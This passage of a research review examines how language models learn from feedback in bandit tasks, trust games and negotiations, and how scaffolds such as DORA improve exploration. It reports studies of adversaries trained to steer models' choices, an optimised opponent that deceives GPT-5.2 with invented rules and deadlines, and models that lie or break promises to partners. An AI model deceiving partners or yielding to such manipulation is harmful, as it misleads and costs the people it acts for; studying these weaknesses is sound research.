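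This may explain the high figures. If a model nearly always settles on one planet, a target share of 57% over many runs mostly means that it settled on X in somewhat more than half of them. The adversary then only has to influence which planet the model settles on. The 93% to 95% under attack is about the share of trials that the newer models in the March 2026 study spent on one of two equal arms without an adversary. The adversary may therefore have determined which arm the models stuck to without making them stick to it more firmly.

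### Whether choosing the target is a mistake

Each arm has 25 rewards across the 100 trials, so a model that always picks the target collects 25. Choosing at random also earns 25 on average. When an adversary sets the rewards, theorists usually measure regret against the best single arm in hindsight, and by that standard a model that always picks the target has zero regret.

A chooser can earn more than 25 rewards only by switching between the arms at the right times. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) used an adaptive rule under the same budget to bias people's choices. People who picked the target on 40% to 60% of trials earned 28 rewards on average, while everyone else averaged 24.6. The rule tended to leave the non-target arm's rewards for the end of the run, where people who were still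 exploring could find them. The researchers did not assign people to explore more or less, so the difference of about three rewards is only a rough estimate of how many rewards people lose by sticking to one arm.

Earnings are even less informative in the ordinary runs. Zhang and colleagues report that people earned about one more reward per run than GPT-3.5, a statistically significant difference. But if each planet gives a reward with probability 0.25 on every trial, regardless of earlier trials, every strategy earns 25 rewards per run on average. The human data came from the earlier studies, and Dan and Loewenstein collected theirs with fixed reward schedules, where well-timed choices can earn more rewards. The difference could come from those schedules or from chance, so it isn't evidence that people learned better.

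The attack shows that whoever controls the timing of rewards can largely determine which of two equally good options these models choose. That could matter to a third party, such as one of two equally reliable suppliers competing for an automated buyer's orders. The attack doesn't show that the models would pass up a better option.

To test that, the adversary would have to place fewer rewards on the target than on the other arm. The greedy algorithm would fail such a test badly. Suppose the target gives a reward only on trials 1 and 2, and the other arm gives one on every trial from 3 onwards. The greedy algorithm tries each arm once, gets a reward only from the target, and then sticks with the target. It picks the target 99 times and collects one reward, while the other arm would have given 98. A language model that did the same would clearly be making a mistake.

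### Would a fixed schedule work as well?

Training a learner model and an adversary takes a lot of work, so a useful baseline is how much of the effect a simple list of rewards could achieve. Dan and Loewenstein's work on people gives the best comparison. They define choice engineering as shaping choices with a quantitative model of the chooser, rather than with rules of thumb from psychology. To compare the two approaches, they announced a competition on the 100-trial task. Entrants could submit a static schedule, which fixes every reward in advance, or a dynamic one, which sets rewards based on the person's choices.

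In their announcement, they demonstrated the idea on a simulated Q-learner, which estimates each arm's value from past rewards and usually picks the arm with the higher estimate. The adversary's training method shares the name because it also estimates values from rewards, but here the Q-learner is the chooser being attacked. The naive static schedule puts the target arm's 25 rewards at the start of the run and the other arm's 25 at the end. Searching for the schedule that would bias a Q-learner most produces a better one.

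Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered the competition with a hand-written dynamic rule that uses no trained network or learner model. It first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that people can follow the pattern. If someone tries the other arm, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. The rule places rewards on the other arm only when the target also has one, or at the end of the run.

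| Chooser | Schedule | Reacts to choices? | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Naive: target's rewards first, other arm's last | No | 55% |
| Q-learner | Optimised for a Q-learner | No | 64% |
| Q-learner | Optimised for a different model of choice | No | 53% |
| Q-learner | Dan and Loewenstein's trained network | Yes | 70% |
| Q-learner | Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary | Yes | 73% |
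| People | Leading static schedule in the competition | No | About 65% |
| People | Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' rule | Yes | 70% |
| People | Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary | Yes | 70% |

The 65% is an estimate based on the reported difference between the hand-written rule and that schedule. The last two rows come from separate experiments, though both recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for the same task. With people, the trained adversary did no better than a rule that three researchers wrote from intuition, and a list of rewards fixed in advance came within about five points of both.

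In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude from the competition that choice engineering works best. This seems to conflict with Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' report that the hand-written rule outperformed every other entry. The two claims would be compatible if Dan and colleagues' conclusion applies only to static schedules.

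Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary that received no information about people's choices, but for a different task. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. An adversary can therefore have some effect without reacting to the individual, though this one changed the order of the shapes rather than the rewards.

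Zhang and colleagues did not test a fixed schedule on language models, but we can estimate how the naive schedule would affect two simple choosers. The greedy algorithm tries both arms at the start, when only the target pays, so the non-target arm's average stays at zero and greedy would pick the target on 99 of the 100 trials. The second chooser starts on a random arm, always stays after a win, and switches after 5% of losses, regardless of earlier trials. It would pick the target on only about 54% of trials, because it switches between the arms during the 50 trials when neither pays and then tends to stay on the non-target arm at the end.

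GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 look more like the greedy algorithm, since they settled on a planet soon after it paid and kept choosing it through long series of losses. The naive schedule would therefore probably have steered them nearly as well as the trained adversary did. GPT-3.5 switched when the target stopped paying, so the adversary's ability to react to its choices may have mattered more. Testing this with a hundred runs of the naive schedule would take only 10,000 calls per model, the same number that Zhang and colleagues used to collect GPT-4's ordinary choices.

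Dan and Loewenstein suggest judging models of choice by how well schedules designed with them shape behaviour. This works when a schedule designed for the wrong chooser fails, as it did in their simulations. Dezfouli and colleagues similarly found that their adversary for people got a simulated Q-learner to pick the target only 55% of the time, and their adversary for Q-learners got the learner model of human choices to pick it only 58% of the time. But if almost any schedule that rewards the target early can get a language model to favour it, a successful attack is little evidence that the learner model is accurate.

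### What a failed attack would mean

GPT-3.5 ended at 68%, well below the other models, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its flexibility. That is plausible given how it switched, but an attack can also be weak because the learner model predicts the chooser badly or the adversary has not trained well enough.

There is a real risk that the learner model will predict poorly, because it is trained on ordinary runs but must predict choices under very unusual rewards. If an arm gives a reward a quarter of the time, the chance that it does so on five given trials in a row is about one in a thousand, but the adversary may open with such a series. Dezfouli and colleagues warn about this problem, known as covariate shift, and kept their networks small partly to limit it. A language model that stays on one planet for 95 trials also provides few examples of what would make it leave.

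A useful check is to compare the attack on the real chooser with the same attack on its learner model. If the adversary steers the learner model easily but not the real chooser, the learner model is probably wrong. If it can't steer even the learner model, either the training failed or the behaviour in the records is hard to exploit.

Even if the attack truly fails, the model may not be learning well. A chooser that picks at random will choose the target half the time, and one that always picks planet Y will never choose it. The adversary can't influence either one because both ignore their rewards. To show that it learns well from feedback, a resistant model would therefore also have to pass an ordinary bandit test with unequal arms.

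All four language models are now several generations old, so these percentages don't describe current systems. The four were easy to steer because they rarely switched choices. The models in the March 2026 study also rarely switched, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash switched more readily in the April 2026 task, where payoffs changed. It might be harder for an adversary to hide 25 rewards from models that switch more often, unless it could learn to predict the switches.

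## Testing models against a strategic partner in a trust game

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the four models from their bandit attack in a trust game. A model that goes along with its partner in a trust game can lose money, whereas a model in the bandit attack lost nothing by following the adversary to the target arm.

### One round of the game

An investor and a trustee play ten rounds. In each round, the investor receives 20 units and decides how many to send to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns any share of the tripled money. If the investor sends $x$ units and the trustee returns a share $r$, they earn

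$$\text{investor} = 20 - x + 3rx, \qquad \text{trustee} = 3(1-r)x$$

Suppose the investor sends 10 units and keeps 10. The trustee receives 30 and returns half, so the investor finishes the round with 25 units and the trustee with 15. Other choices give these results:

| Units sent | Share returned | Investor earns | Trustee earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0% | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 25% | 17.5 | 22.5 |
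| 10 | 50% | 25 | 15 |
| 20 | 0% | 0 | 60 |
| 20 | 50% | 30 | 30 |

Every unit the investor sends adds two units to the pair's total, but the investor gains only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled money. In this experiment the trustee could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the investor lost money at 0% and 25%.

A selfish trustee has a reason to return money only if the investor might send more in later rounds. Round 10 is the last, so the trustee has no reason to return anything, and an investor who expects selfishness sends nothing. The trustee then has no reason to return money in round 9 either, and the same argument works backwards to round 1. However, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, note that human investors typically send about half of their money and earn more than this argument predicts.

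### A random trustee and two trained ones

The language models always played the investor. Each first played 200 runs with a trustee that picked one of the five repayment levels at random. Such a trustee returns half on average, so an investor earns about 300 units per run by sending everything, 250 by sending 10 units every round, and 200 by sending nothing. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely sent more than 10 units, even after the trustee had returned 80% or more. DeepSeek-V3's investments changed least in response to the previous repayment, and Gemini 1.5's changed most.

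Zhang and colleagues then used these runs to train two adversaries for each model, with the same method as in the bandit task. They trained one, called MAX, to earn as much as possible for itself and the other, called FAIR, to make both players' earnings equal. Each adversary played 50 runs against its model. The human results came from Dezfouli and colleagues, who had 209 people play with a MAX trustee and 155 with a FAIR one.

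MAX earned 377 units against GPT-3.5 and 273 against people. GPT-3.5 and the people both kept investing heavily although they got little back. Against Gemini 1.5, MAX earned 205 units while Gemini earned 224. MAX also earned less than GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 when it played them.

On average, Gemini and MAX earned 429 units together, 229 more than if Gemini had sent nothing. Because each unit sent was tripled, Gemini must have sent about 114 of its 200 units. MAX returned about 40% of the tripled money, so Gemini finished with 24 units more than it would have kept by sending nothing, even though MAX played only for its own gain.

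By the same arithmetic, GPT-3.5 almost certainly lost money. The trustee took 377 units, so GPT-3.5 would have had to send 94% of everything it received to break even at 200. The trustee took 273 units from people, who would have broken even by sending 68%, so they may not have lost money.

### What low investment protects and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues compare the investor's earnings with the trustee's, which makes cautious models look good. An investor who sends 5 units a round can't earn less than the trustee, even if the trustee returns nothing, and one who never sends anything wins by 200 to 0. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 sent so little that MAX had to make occasional high repayments to keep them investing. Sending little protected them, but a program that did so regardless of its partner's behavior would have been equally protected.

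With the FAIR trustee, caution became expensive. If both players earn the same amount, each gets half of the total, which is

$$\frac{20 + 2x}{2} = 10 + x$$

units per round. An investor who sends everything earns 30 per round, or 300 per run. One who sends 5 units a round earns only 150 per run, less than the 200 for sending nothing, because an equal split also counts the units the investor kept. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 steadily reduced their investments even when FAIR made moderate repayments, and both sides earned less as a result. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. Some of it may have been sensible, though, since a trustee that equalises earnings in this way is a bad partner for anyone who sends less than 10 units.

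People kept their investments high with FAIR even as its repayments fell from the third round on, and both sides earned a lot. GPT-3.5 also kept investing in early rounds when it got little or nothing back, and FAIR had to repay it more later to even out their earnings. Gemini raised its investment after high early repayments and then held it at a moderate level.

### Why GPT-3.5 did well in one task and badly in the other

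GPT-3.5 was the hardest model to steer in the bandit task, but in the trust game the adversary earned more against it than against the other models. Zhang and colleagues attribute both results to a tendency to explore, which they think led GPT-3.5 to take more risks with the trustee. However, GPT-3.5 lost money by continuing to invest after poor repayments, which is not exploration because it repeats an action that had gone badly.

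A simpler explanation is that a different habit hurts the model in each task. The bandit adversary benefits when a model sticks with one arm, and the MAX trustee benefits when it keeps sending a lot. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 responded weakly to feedback in both tasks, but their usual choice in the trust game happened to be safe. A single robustness score for these models would therefore depend mostly on which tasks the tester included.

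### Trustees that follow a fixed rule

The investor's best strategy is hard to determine when the trustee adapts. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan avoided this problem by using a program as the trustee, which always returned a fixed 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled money. The investor had $10 in each of ten rounds. They told each model to be profit-maximising, helpful or risk-seeking, and scored its earnings as a share of the maximum possible with that trustee. The table adds two simple strategies for comparison.

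| Sender | Instruction | Receiver returns 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends nothing | – | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| o1-mini | Profit-maximising | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| o3-mini | Profit-maximising | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Profit-maximising | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Always sends everything | – | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| o3-mini | Risk-seeking | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Risk-seeking | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
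| o3-mini | Helpful | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Helpful | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

When told to maximise profit, o1-mini scored exactly the same as a program that never sends anything. Under the risk-seeking instruction, o3-mini matched a program that always sends everything. Neither showed any sign of learning from the receiver. But DeepSeek-R1 often began by sending a small amount and sent more if money came back.

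In the helpful condition, o3-mini sent about $94 in total to each receiver that returned money and only about $8 to the one that didn't. This model could therefore adapt to its partner, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the OpenAI models could not reason about repeated interaction. The instruction to maximise profit seems to have stopped it from adapting.

This failure resembles that of the greedy algorithm, because a sender who sends nothing never finds out whether the receiver is trustworthy. The test made this problem worse by resetting the conversation each round and giving the model only the average amount returned so far, the number of rounds left, and confirmation that the receiver was the same. If the model has sent nothing, that average is zero however generous the receiver is. The reset may also explain why o1-mini's reasoning described the task as a "one-shot game",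 though DeepSeek-R1 got the same prompts and did plan ahead.

### Cooperation and forgiveness in repeated games

Most other work on repeated games uses the prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperation in round 3. Defecting earns the most against a partner who always cooperates, so GPT-4's continued defection is not necessarily a failure to learn. When the researchers told it in advance what the partner would do, it defected in every round.

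A coordination game gave clearer evidence of a weakness. In this game, both players earn something only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to match a partner that alternated, although it could predict the partner's choices. It did better when the prompt asked it to predict the partner's choice before making its own.

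More recent models differ greatly in how they treat a partner. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These two rates are hard to compare because the models faced different sets of opponents, and a model that returns cooperation will cooperate less with partners who defect. The rates after each type of move are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8% of its partners' cooperative moves and 4.5% of their defections, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated after 2.1% and 1.0%, respectively. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after defections (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so an opponent could profit by defecting.

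Affonso separates models that reciprocate from models that hold grudges, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated after only 0.3% of defections. This rate can't distinguish the two, because a player who copies the partner's last move and one who never forgives both defect right after the partner does. They differ only once the partner cooperates again, which is the situation Akata and colleagues tested. Another limitation is that the frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once.

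Models also behave differently near the end of the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of games in round 9 but in none in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. An investor who learned to trust a partner like Gemini 3 Pro over nine rounds would lose out in the tenth.

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) points out that high trust is not always good, because the right amount depends on the partner. The right amount also depends on the game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models announce their moves before making them. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game but did so 62% of the time in another. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both broke almost all of their promises, so a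 count of broken promises would barely distinguish them. But GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive meal, while Llama announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, and the Llama groups earned more.

Some of these models adjusted to outcomes. In the restaurant game, Claude broke 100% of its promises in the first round, 6% in the second and 12% to 28% in later rounds. Shi and colleagues caution that this change could be a reaction to the prompt rather than strategic learning.

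### Opponents that adapt, in newer tests

The newest models tested against a fitted opponent are still predictable. In the game from *Do Language Models Mix?*, where a player must randomise to avoid being exploited, the researcher used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to measure the opponent's gain. The opponent earned 23.6% more against GPT-6 Luna than against ideal play, 25.8% more against Claude Haiku 5.5 and 15.9% more against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Much of this weakness came from difficulty producing random choices, since giving the models a random-number generator cut the gains to 3.7%, –1.5% and 6.6%.

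In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) built an opponent that could also talk. A search program wrote variants of the opponent's instructions, had each variant play against the target model, and kept those that earned the most. In one game, two players divide 100 units and each has costs of 30, so an agreement leaves 40 units of profit to share. Without an agreement, both get zero. Before the search, the opponent averaged 20.25 units in profit against GPT-5.2, about an even split. Afterwards it averaged 39.10, and GPT-5.2 averaged a loss of 13.10.

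Those two averages add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that GPT-5.2 refused to agree in about 7 of 20 games. In the other 13, it accepted deals that lost it about 20 units each, when it could have walked away and lost nothing. The five other models also lost money on average. In many of the winning conversations, the opponent made false claims about the rules or invented deadlines and penalties. The test therefore measures gullibility as much as learning from outcomes. The MAX trustee could not make such claims because it could only choose repayments.

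The researchers then had each model summarise its worst losses as a short list of rules and added the list to its prompt. GPT-5.2's average rose to a profit of 9.30 against the same opponent. This was an easy test because the rules described that opponent's tactics. The researchers report preliminary evidence that the rules also worked in most cases against a newly optimised opponent.

A small model can also learn this kind of exploitation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The two players exchanged messages and then divided coins worth ten times more to one of them. After about 50 training steps, the small model began earning more than the large one, sometimes by lying about which player valued the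 coins more. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that trained models could also steer an opponent that was still learning, towards exploitation in some games and cooperation in others.

Piche and colleagues found that reciprocity protected agents better than trust or suspicion alone. Agents trained to maximise the pair's total reward earned 17.5 points per round against greedy opponents, who earned 50.6. Agents trained to return both cooperation and greed earned 26.2, close to the 27.5 that two greedy players each earn, while their greedy opponents earned 30.0. These reciprocating agents still earned about 42 when paired with each other. A new opponent trained to exploit one of them learned to cooperate. However, two of the method's eight training runs produced greedy agents instead of reciprocating ones.

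## Helping a model learn from feedback without training it

Piche and colleagues made their agents reciprocate by changing the model's weights, which most users of a commercial model can't do. Users can still change what the model reads, how much of the decision they leave to it, and how its output becomes an action. Each of these approaches puts an ordinary program between the model and the task, so part of any improvement may come from the program.

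### Showing the model only its successes

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, tested whether models can learn to classify text when they are told only whether each answer was right. This is a contextual bandit, a task in which the chooser sees information before each choice and the best arm depends on it. In Banking77, one of their five datasets, the model reads a bank customer's message and must name one of 77 categories. The prompt never lists the categories, though the researchers constrained the model's output, presumably to valid names. A run had 5,000 or 10,000 messages, and the researchers regularly measured accuracy on 500 others.

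The simplest method puts every past message, answer and piece of feedback into the prompt. It barely worked on Banking77, where Llama 3.1 8B fell from 17% to 10% accuracy and Qwen2.5 7B rose from 6% to 17%. Keeping only the correct answers and raising the decoding temperature to 2 brought Llama to 65% and Qwen to 57%.

This second method was unstable, partly because of the high temperature, and accuracy sometimes dropped sharply before recovering. At lower temperatures accuracy was steadier but stopped improving at a lower level. The researchers therefore kept the temperature at 1 and added randomness to the prompt instead. For each new message, the program includes each past success with probability 0.1, so the model sees a different sample of its successes each time.

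With this change, Qwen reached 72% on Banking77 and 84% on CLINC150, which has 150 categories. Filling the prompt with correct examples written by people gave 86% and 96%. Accuracy also rose more steadily. For Qwen on Banking77, the rank correlation between accuracy and time, which is 1 if accuracy rises at every test, went from 0.69 to 0.99. But the change did not always reduce mistakes along the way. On CLINC150, Llama made 2,790 mistakes in 10,000 messages with the random samples and 2,280 without them.

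Larger models gained more. On Banking77, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (500 million parameters) rose from 15% to 36%, and the largest (72 billion) rose from 21% to 79%.

The researchers also varied the feedback. The table shows Llama's final accuracy when the program drew random samples from different kinds of history.

| Past answers in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None (start of the run) | 17% | 25% |
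| Correct ones only | 66% | 81% |
| All, with correct feedback | 46% | 58% |
| All, with 10% of the feedback reversed | 39% | 59% |
| All, with all of the feedback reversed | 28% | 45% |
| All, with no feedback | 31% | 39% |
| Wrong ones only | 21% | 21% |

The gains without feedback are about 14 percentage points on both datasets, roughly a quarter of the full gain, though Monea and colleagues call them negligible. So some of the improvement came just from seeing earlier messages and the model's own guesses. The gain without feedback disappeared when the researchers replaced the category names with meaningless numbers, but with feedback, Llama still went from 2% to 35% on the numbered version of Banking77.

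Adding a model's own wrong answers to the prompt lowered accuracy, even when the feedback correctly marked them as wrong. The models had to answer without a chain of thought, and the researchers suggest that explicit reasoning might help them learn from errors.

Both the program and the model contribute to the learning. The program stores the correct guesses and shows the model only those, and the model uses them as examples to classify messages it has never seen. A standard text classifier trained on the same correct guesses might do the same, so it would be a useful baseline.

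Hiding failures is safe in this task because a correct answer is always correct, but it would be harmful in the five-arm bandit. Suppose the model has tried a weak arm 50 times and the best arm 5 times. At their average rates, the weak arm has given 20 rewards and the best arm 3, so a prompt that shows only successes would contain 20 lines in favour of the weak arm and 3 in favour of the best one.

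The random samples also take a lot of computation, because the prompt is different each time and the computer can't reuse its earlier work. Llama processed about 102 million tokens in one Banking77 run, or roughly 10,000 per message. A version that needs less computation keeps eight prompts, picks one at random for each message, and adds each new success to each prompt with probability 0.1. This cut the count to about 540,000 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy for Llama. But with the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, one of the eight prompts became biased towards a single category, and the bias spread to the others until accuracy collapsed. Phi needed at least 32 prompts to avoid this.

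### Using the model only to judge the evidence

A designer can also give the model only part of the task, rather than a better record. Harris and Slivkins tested whether a model is more useful for exploiting known data or for suggesting what to explore. A revised version of their paper includes GPT-5 models.

In the exploitation test, models saw the rewards from all five arms in every round and had to name the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to do worse as the history grew longer, while GPT-5 mini was always right. GPT-4 may therefore have failed on raw histories in 2024 partly because it made arithmetic errors, which newer models can avoid.

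Exploitation is harder when the best arm depends on the context. In another test, a screen showed a list of numbers, and each button's average reward was a linear function of those numbers. The model saw earlier lists and rewards, then chose a button for a new list. GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size. GPT-4 overtook GPT-5.2 when GPT-4 could write and run Python code, but the experiment then cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without code.

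A program can also select which past rounds the model sees. In a larger version with five buttons and 1,000 past rounds, GPT-4o chose correctly about half the time when the prompt contained only the rounds most similar to the current one, compared with 20% for random guessing. Grouping similar rounds, averaging each group and showing the averages closest to the current round raised this to about 60%. Linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to the data, did much better than any version of GPT-4o.

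Regression had an advantage in that test because the rewards were linear, but it also did better than the models in a text-based task where they weren't. The model had to decide whether to pet an animal, eat some food or use a tool, and the rewards depended on combinations of objects and the time of day. Linear regression was right only about 70% of the time, but every version of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse, and GPT-4o with access to code did worst.

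In a film-recommendation test with ratings from 0 to 5, regression averaged 4.06. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.46 with the full history of 200 rounds and 3.83 with only the ten most similar cases. The same selection raised the much smaller GPT-5 nano from 2.73 to 3.86, so well-chosen examples made up for the difference in size. Replacing the history with ten group averages lowered both models' scores, which shows that a summary can discard information the model needs.

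### Putting the model inside a bandit algorithm

If a model can estimate rewards but doesn't explore, a standard algorithm can do the exploring. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built two systems of this kind. On each trial, the program asks the language model to predict each arm's reward, one arm at a time, from a numerical description of that arm and the descriptions and rewards of the arms chosen so far.

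The first system loosely imitates Thompson sampling. It picks the arm with the highest prediction and explores through the randomness of the model's output, starting with a high decoding temperature and lowering it over the run. The imitation is loose because the randomness decreases on a fixed schedule, even for an arm the system has hardly tried.

The second system sets the temperature to 0 and explores by an explicit rule. If $\hat r_i$ is the predicted reward of arm $i$ and $\hat r_{\text{best}}$ is the highest prediction, each of the other arms gets the probability

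$$p_i = \frac{1}{\mu + \gamma(\hat r_{\text{best}} - \hat r_i)}$$

and the arm with the highest prediction gets whatever remains. The constants $\mu$ and $\gamma$ control how much the system explores. For example, with three arms, predictions of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, $\mu = 3$ and $\gamma = 5$, the probabilities are 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. If the third arm is really the best and merely had an unlucky start, the system will still try it about once in six trials until the model corrects its prediction.

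In 16-arm tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo, both systems had lower regret than the same model choosing arms directly. The version based on Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, while the other gave more consistent results.

The Thompson version's advantage over direct choice depended on what the model already knew. In one text task, where the arms were names of concepts and the model had to match one to a passage, the two methods worked about equally well. In another, the arms were product categories identified only by numbers, so the model couldn't guess their meaning and had to learn from the rewards. The Thompson version did much better on this task with both GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, and in a follow-up its lead was larger with 30 arms than with 10.

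Sun and colleagues mainly compared their systems with a language model that chooses directly. A harder test would be to compare them with a standard bandit algorithm that predicts rewards with linear regression, especially since regression beat the language models in Harris and Slivkins' tests. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the language model improves the bandit algorithm or only benefits from it.

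These systems also need many more calls to the model. With 16 arms, 100 trials take 1,600 calls instead of 100. Sun and colleagues' third system handles feedback that only shows which of two arms is better. It compares each arm with the other 15 to choose the first arm and makes another 16 predictions to choose the second, for 256 calls per trial.

Learning in these systems also depends on both the model and the surrounding algorithm. The model's predictions change as the history grows, and the algorithm makes sure the history contains useful evidence.

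### Letting the model propose the options

A bandit algorithm that has to try every arm can't work well when there are more arms than trials. One of Harris and Slivkins' exploration tests had 1,682 films as arms and 1,000 trials, so UCB would still have been trying films for the first time when the run ended. They asked a language model to pick a short, varied list of films without telling it anything about the user. UCB then learned which film on the list that user liked best.

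UCB earned about 735 of a possible 1,000 points with ten films chosen by Mistral-7B, 672 with ten chosen by Qwen-2.5, and 570 with ten random films. With 19 films, it earned 675 and 678 using the two models' lists, and 617 using a list of one random film from each genre. A longer list is more likely to include something the user likes, but UCB needs more trials to find it, which may be why the score with Mistral's list fell.

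In this test, the language model wrote the list before the first trial, so it used only what it already knew about films and learned nothing from feedback. Writing a list takes only one call for each user, so this approach uses the least computation of any in this section. But UCB can't find the best film if it's missing from the list. Both baselines ignored how well liked each film was, so a list of the most popular films might have done better than either.

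In another test, GPT-4o suggested titles for scientific papers after reading their abstracts, and the reward was how similar a title was to the real one. Across six fields of physics, a single suggestion scored between 0.63 and 0.81. With UCB choosing among five suggestions, the scores were only slightly higher, between 0.68 and 0.83, so most of the reward came from reading the abstract.

### Choosing among complete actions

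*DORA Explorer* (April 2026) changes how the model's output becomes an action. Raising the decoding temperature makes individual tokens more random, but the result may be the same action in different words, or no valid action at all. DORA applies the randomness to complete actions instead. In its general form, it works like this:

1. The program asks the model whether to act greedily or explore. If the answer is greedy, it takes the model's top choice.
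2. If the answer is explore, it asks for a list of up to 20 possible actions and removes any that the model has already tried in the same situation.
3. It scores each remaining action by how probable the model finds its wording.
4. It draws one action at random, favouring those with higher scores.

For the score, the program takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token in the action. It calculates the mean and variance of these values and rescales both so that they run from 0 to 1 across the list. If $m(a)$ and $v(a)$ are the rescaled mean and variance, the score and the probability of choosing action $a$ are

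$$s(a) = 0.8\,m(a) - 0.2\,v(a), \qquad P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda s(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda s(b)}}$$

The variance term penalises actions that contain a few very improbable tokens; such actions are often malformed. $\lambda$ works like the inverse temperature in the fitted models described earlier, so a higher value favours the top-scoring action more strongly. The score is not an estimate of reward, and it reflects rewards only if the record in the prompt makes the model more likely to name a good action.

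In the bandit version, a fixed schedule raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 40 over the run, slowly at first. The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B on the five-arm task with a gap of 0.2. The prompt listed the number of tries and average reward for each arm. The model's results are averages over 20 runs, and the row for random choice is calculated.

| Chooser | Regret, 200 trials | Suffix failures | Regret, 500 trials | Suffix failures |
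|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 13.7 | 2% | 17.6 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 17.6 | 0% | 25.7 | 0% |
| Greedy | 20.3 | 47% | 48.5 | 47% |
| Random choice | 32 | 0% | 80 | 0% |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 36.0 | 90% | 90.0 | 90% |
| Llama, temperature 0.7 | 36.0 | 90% | 90.0 | 90% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 38.4 | 95% | 86.9 | 85% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 28.5 | 25% | 34.6 | 0% |
| Llama, temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 21.7 | 10% | 37.2 | 0% |
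| Llama with DORA | 15.3 | 0% | 28.7 | 0% |

At temperatures up to 1, Llama did worse than random choice. Its regret at temperature 0 exactly matches that of a model that pressed a single button throughout each run and happened to pick the best one in two runs out of 20. Such a model would never get an average for the other buttons. Making it try every button once at the start, which researchers have also tested with Gemma 2, would at least provide those averages.

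DORA brought regret close to that of Thompson sampling. It also had no suffix failures, but this is less impressive because its schedule almost guarantees it. Halfway through a run, $\lambda$ is only about 3, so an arm that scores 0.4 below each of the other four still has a 7% chance of being chosen. The best arm will therefore probably be chosen again even if the model has learned little. Regret is the better measure here, and at 500 trials DORA's advantage over a plain temperature of 1.5 was only about 6 points.

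The researchers also tuned DORA's settings on the 200-trial task, which may make that result look better than it should. DORA did about as well with Qwen-2.5 7B, with a regret of 14.7 over 200 trials. On a harder task with nine arms, DORA's regret was 45.9, barely better than the greedy algorithm's 46.7, but it had suffix failures in only 5% of runs, compared with 52% for greedy.

Most of the exploration in the bandit test comes from the schedule. The model has to favour the better arms once their averages are in the prompt, which a program could do by sorting five numbers. DORA is more useful when the possible actions are open-ended and there is no table of averages to sort.

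In text adventure games, where a player types commands such as "open the wooden door", the researchers let the model set $\lambda$ itself whenever it chose to explore. In one set of cooking games, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 45% of the available points with DORA and at most 31% with the prompting methods used for comparison. Llama-3.1 8B repeated an action in the same situation 185 times with DORA and more than 600 times with every other method.

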